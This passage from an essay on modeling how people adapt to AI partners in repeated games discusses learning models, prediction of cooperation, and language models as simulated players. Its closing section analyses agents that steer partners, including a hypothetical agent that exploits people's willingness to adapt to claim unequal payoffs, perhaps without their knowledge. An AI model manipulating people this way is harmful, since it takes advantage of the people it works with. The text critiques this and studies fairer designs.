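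The fitted model also suggests that people who learn the same way can end up behaving like different types. In one simulated treatment, with 14 people in each session, cooperation after 10,000 matches ranged from 0% to 79% across the middle 90% of sessions, although every simulated person had the same parameters. The differences came from chance variation in early choices and match lengths. An agent that meets a consistent defector might therefore mistake the result of a few bad matches for a fixed trait, and give up on someone who could cooperate again after better experiences.

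### People with short memories

A simpler approach assumes that the person reacts only to the last few moves. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, cited by Biswas and colleagues, applied this idea to robots in 2016 with a bounded-memory model of human-robot adaptation. Such a model can describe each person by their willingness to adapt, which is the chance that they switch to the robot's way of doing a task after seeing that the robot keeps doing it that way. The robot estimates this chance during the task and can then lead people who seem willing to switch and follow those who don't.

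In the ten-round stag hunt, suppose a person starts with the safe task and, after each round in which the agent joins, has probability a of switching permanently to joining. An agent that joins every time earns 66 on average if a is 0.5, and 34 if a is 0.1. Always playing safe would earn it 30, so joining every time does better if a is above about 0.08.

If a person's memory is bounded, there is also a limit on how long the agent must wait to see the effect of a steady policy. The impossibility theorem shows that no such limit exists in general. However, a bounded-memory model ignores slow changes. For example, a person who has put up with months of bad experiences may not forget them after two good rounds.

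### Models that use the history of play

A learned model can represent adaptation without a theory of it if its inputs include the game's history so far. In *Predicting Human Cooperation*, Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) built such a model from 168,386 decisions in 30 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. One equation predicts a person's first move from the features of the game. Another predicts every later move from those features, the round number and both players' previous moves.

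For each version of the game, they fitted the regression to the other 29 and used it to predict people's choices. It correctly predicted about 86% of later moves. A self-tuning form of experience-weighted attraction correctly predicted about 62%, no better than a baseline that used only the average rate of cooperation. The regression had features such as the expected length of the game, while the theory could use only the payoffs, so the result is not clear evidence that learning from data beats a theory of learning.

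The 86% is also less useful to an agent than it seems. People tend to repeat themselves, so the best predictor of a person's next move was their last one. In the stag hunt, someone who plays safe ten times alongside an agent that also plays safe could be repeating their own last move or copying the agent's. Both rules predict those moves perfectly, and their predictions would differ only if the agent switched to hunting stag.

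When Nay and Vorobeychik instead simulated whole games, with no human moves to start from, conditioning on history no longer helped much. A model that used only the features of the game predicted average cooperation slightly better than the full model, but not significantly. In the full model, however, first moves had lasting effects. With average game features, cooperation in later rounds was 18% when everyone's first move was set to defection and 68% when it was set to cooperation.

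Designers can also keep collecting new games and retraining the model, which at least keeps it up to date. Records of how beginners play become outdated as people gain experience. In prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round, Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that people learn to cooperate up to a certain point and then defect. With experience, the first defection comes earlier. A model trained to imitate first-time players would therefore predict that experienced players cooperate for longer than they do.

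Retraining does not answer the Lucas critique. Lucas describes forecasters who constantly adjusted their equations to recent errors, and he credits much of their short-run success to this habit. The adjustments let them track changes in behaviour without knowing the cause, so they could not tell what a new policy would do. A clone retrained every month tracks its users in the same way. It is trained on how people responded to last month's agent, and the next agent will be different.

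More informative records would require the agent to vary its behaviour. If it joined at random in one round out of ten, it would lose an average of 0.06 points a round with a partner whose chance of joining was fixed at 0.2. The person's next move after each attempt would help to show whether they were copying the agent or acting from habit. Such experiments do little harm in a stag hunt but are harder to justify in traffic, where an unexpected move could hurt someone.

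### Language models that hold their level

A designer who wants adaptive partners without recording people might use language models to simulate them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests whether these models change their behaviour over the rounds of a game as people do. In the public goods game it uses, four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens. In the human data that Teo used, contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens a round over ten rounds.

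Teo ran the game with Qwen 2.5 models in 360 combinations of size, randomness, wording and other settings. At every model size, average contributions rose slightly, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions declined in a few combinations, but less steeply than among humans. The models also kept contributing in the final round, even when the instructions identified it as the last.

When Teo directly told the largest model the other players' average contribution, the model raised its own by roughly half a token or more for each extra token in that average, much like people who cooperate if others do. Teo concludes that the models use a fixed depth of reasoning suited to the type of game and don't update their beliefs as they play.

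At least part of this may have another explanation. Each group consisted of copies of one model with the same settings, so it lacked the determined free-riders who usually disappoint the others in human groups. A player who matches the group has little reason to give less while everyone else keeps giving. Mixed groups would better test whether the models update. The models are also small and old by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. Teo notes that stronger models in another benchmark do defect in the last round.

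An agent trained with these stand-ins would still wrongly learn that people keep cooperating without intervention, so it would have no reason to learn how to stop cooperation from declining.

### Influence and manipulation

An agent that can predict how a person will adapt can choose its actions to influence that person. NestRL's agents learned to do this without any instruction to lead. With artificial partners that could make all three salads, the level-2 agent committed to a salad before its partner did in about 80% of episodes, and when it did, the partner adopted the same salad 84% of the time.

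In another version, each partner could make only some of the salads. The agent then learned to pick up a single ingredient and hold it, as if to ask a question. Partners who could make that salad took a median of 12 steps to fetch the matching ingredient, while those who couldn't took 29. When the partner couldn't make that salad, the agent switched in 61% of episodes to one the partner could make. The team succeeded in only 21% of the episodes with a switch, but in none of those without one.

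Leading is harmless here because everyone gets the same reward for every salad. Suppose instead that there are two joint tasks. The first gives the agent 12 points and the person 4, the second gives the agent 4 and the person 12, and both get nothing if they choose different tasks. If the person goes along with whatever the agent starts, an agent that maximizes only its own reward will start the first task every time. After ten rounds the agent has 120 points and the person has 40, although taking turns would have given each of them 80. A designer who measured only completed tasks would miss this inequality, because the team completes a task in every round.

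The objection is that such an agent manipulates people by exploiting their willingness to adapt, perhaps without their knowledge. Better partner models make this more worrying, because an agent that can predict exactly how someone learns can also use those predictions to train them.

A defender of such agents can reply that every policy affects people. The agent that always played safe in the stag hunt ignored its influence on its partner, but it still taught a willing partner to stop trying to cooperate, and both earned less.

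That reply justifies taking influence into account, but it doesn't justify every use of influence. One possible test is whether the influence would still work if the agent announced its policy. In the ten-round stag hunt, an agent could say that it will join every time. If the person believed this, they would join from the first round, and the agent would earn 80 instead of 74.4. Lucas reached a similar conclusion about governments. He thought that governments trying to forecast the responses of citizens must "take the latter into their confidence".

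However, an agent can be open about its plans and still divide the payoffs unfairly. It could announce that it will always start the task that pays it 12, and many people would still go along because they would otherwise get nothing. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, only people with α above 0.5 would prefer nothing. Telling the agent to maximise the sum of both payoffs would not help, since the payoffs add up to 16 in either task. The agent would need a goal that covers how the payoffs are divided over the whole game, such as a penalty for earning more than the person in total.

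People may also find it hard to notice that an agent is leading them. In the 25-person study, participants rated NestRL as significantly more adaptive than PACE, but not significantly more proactive. If NestRL led them as it led its artificial partners, they may have felt that it was adapting to them.
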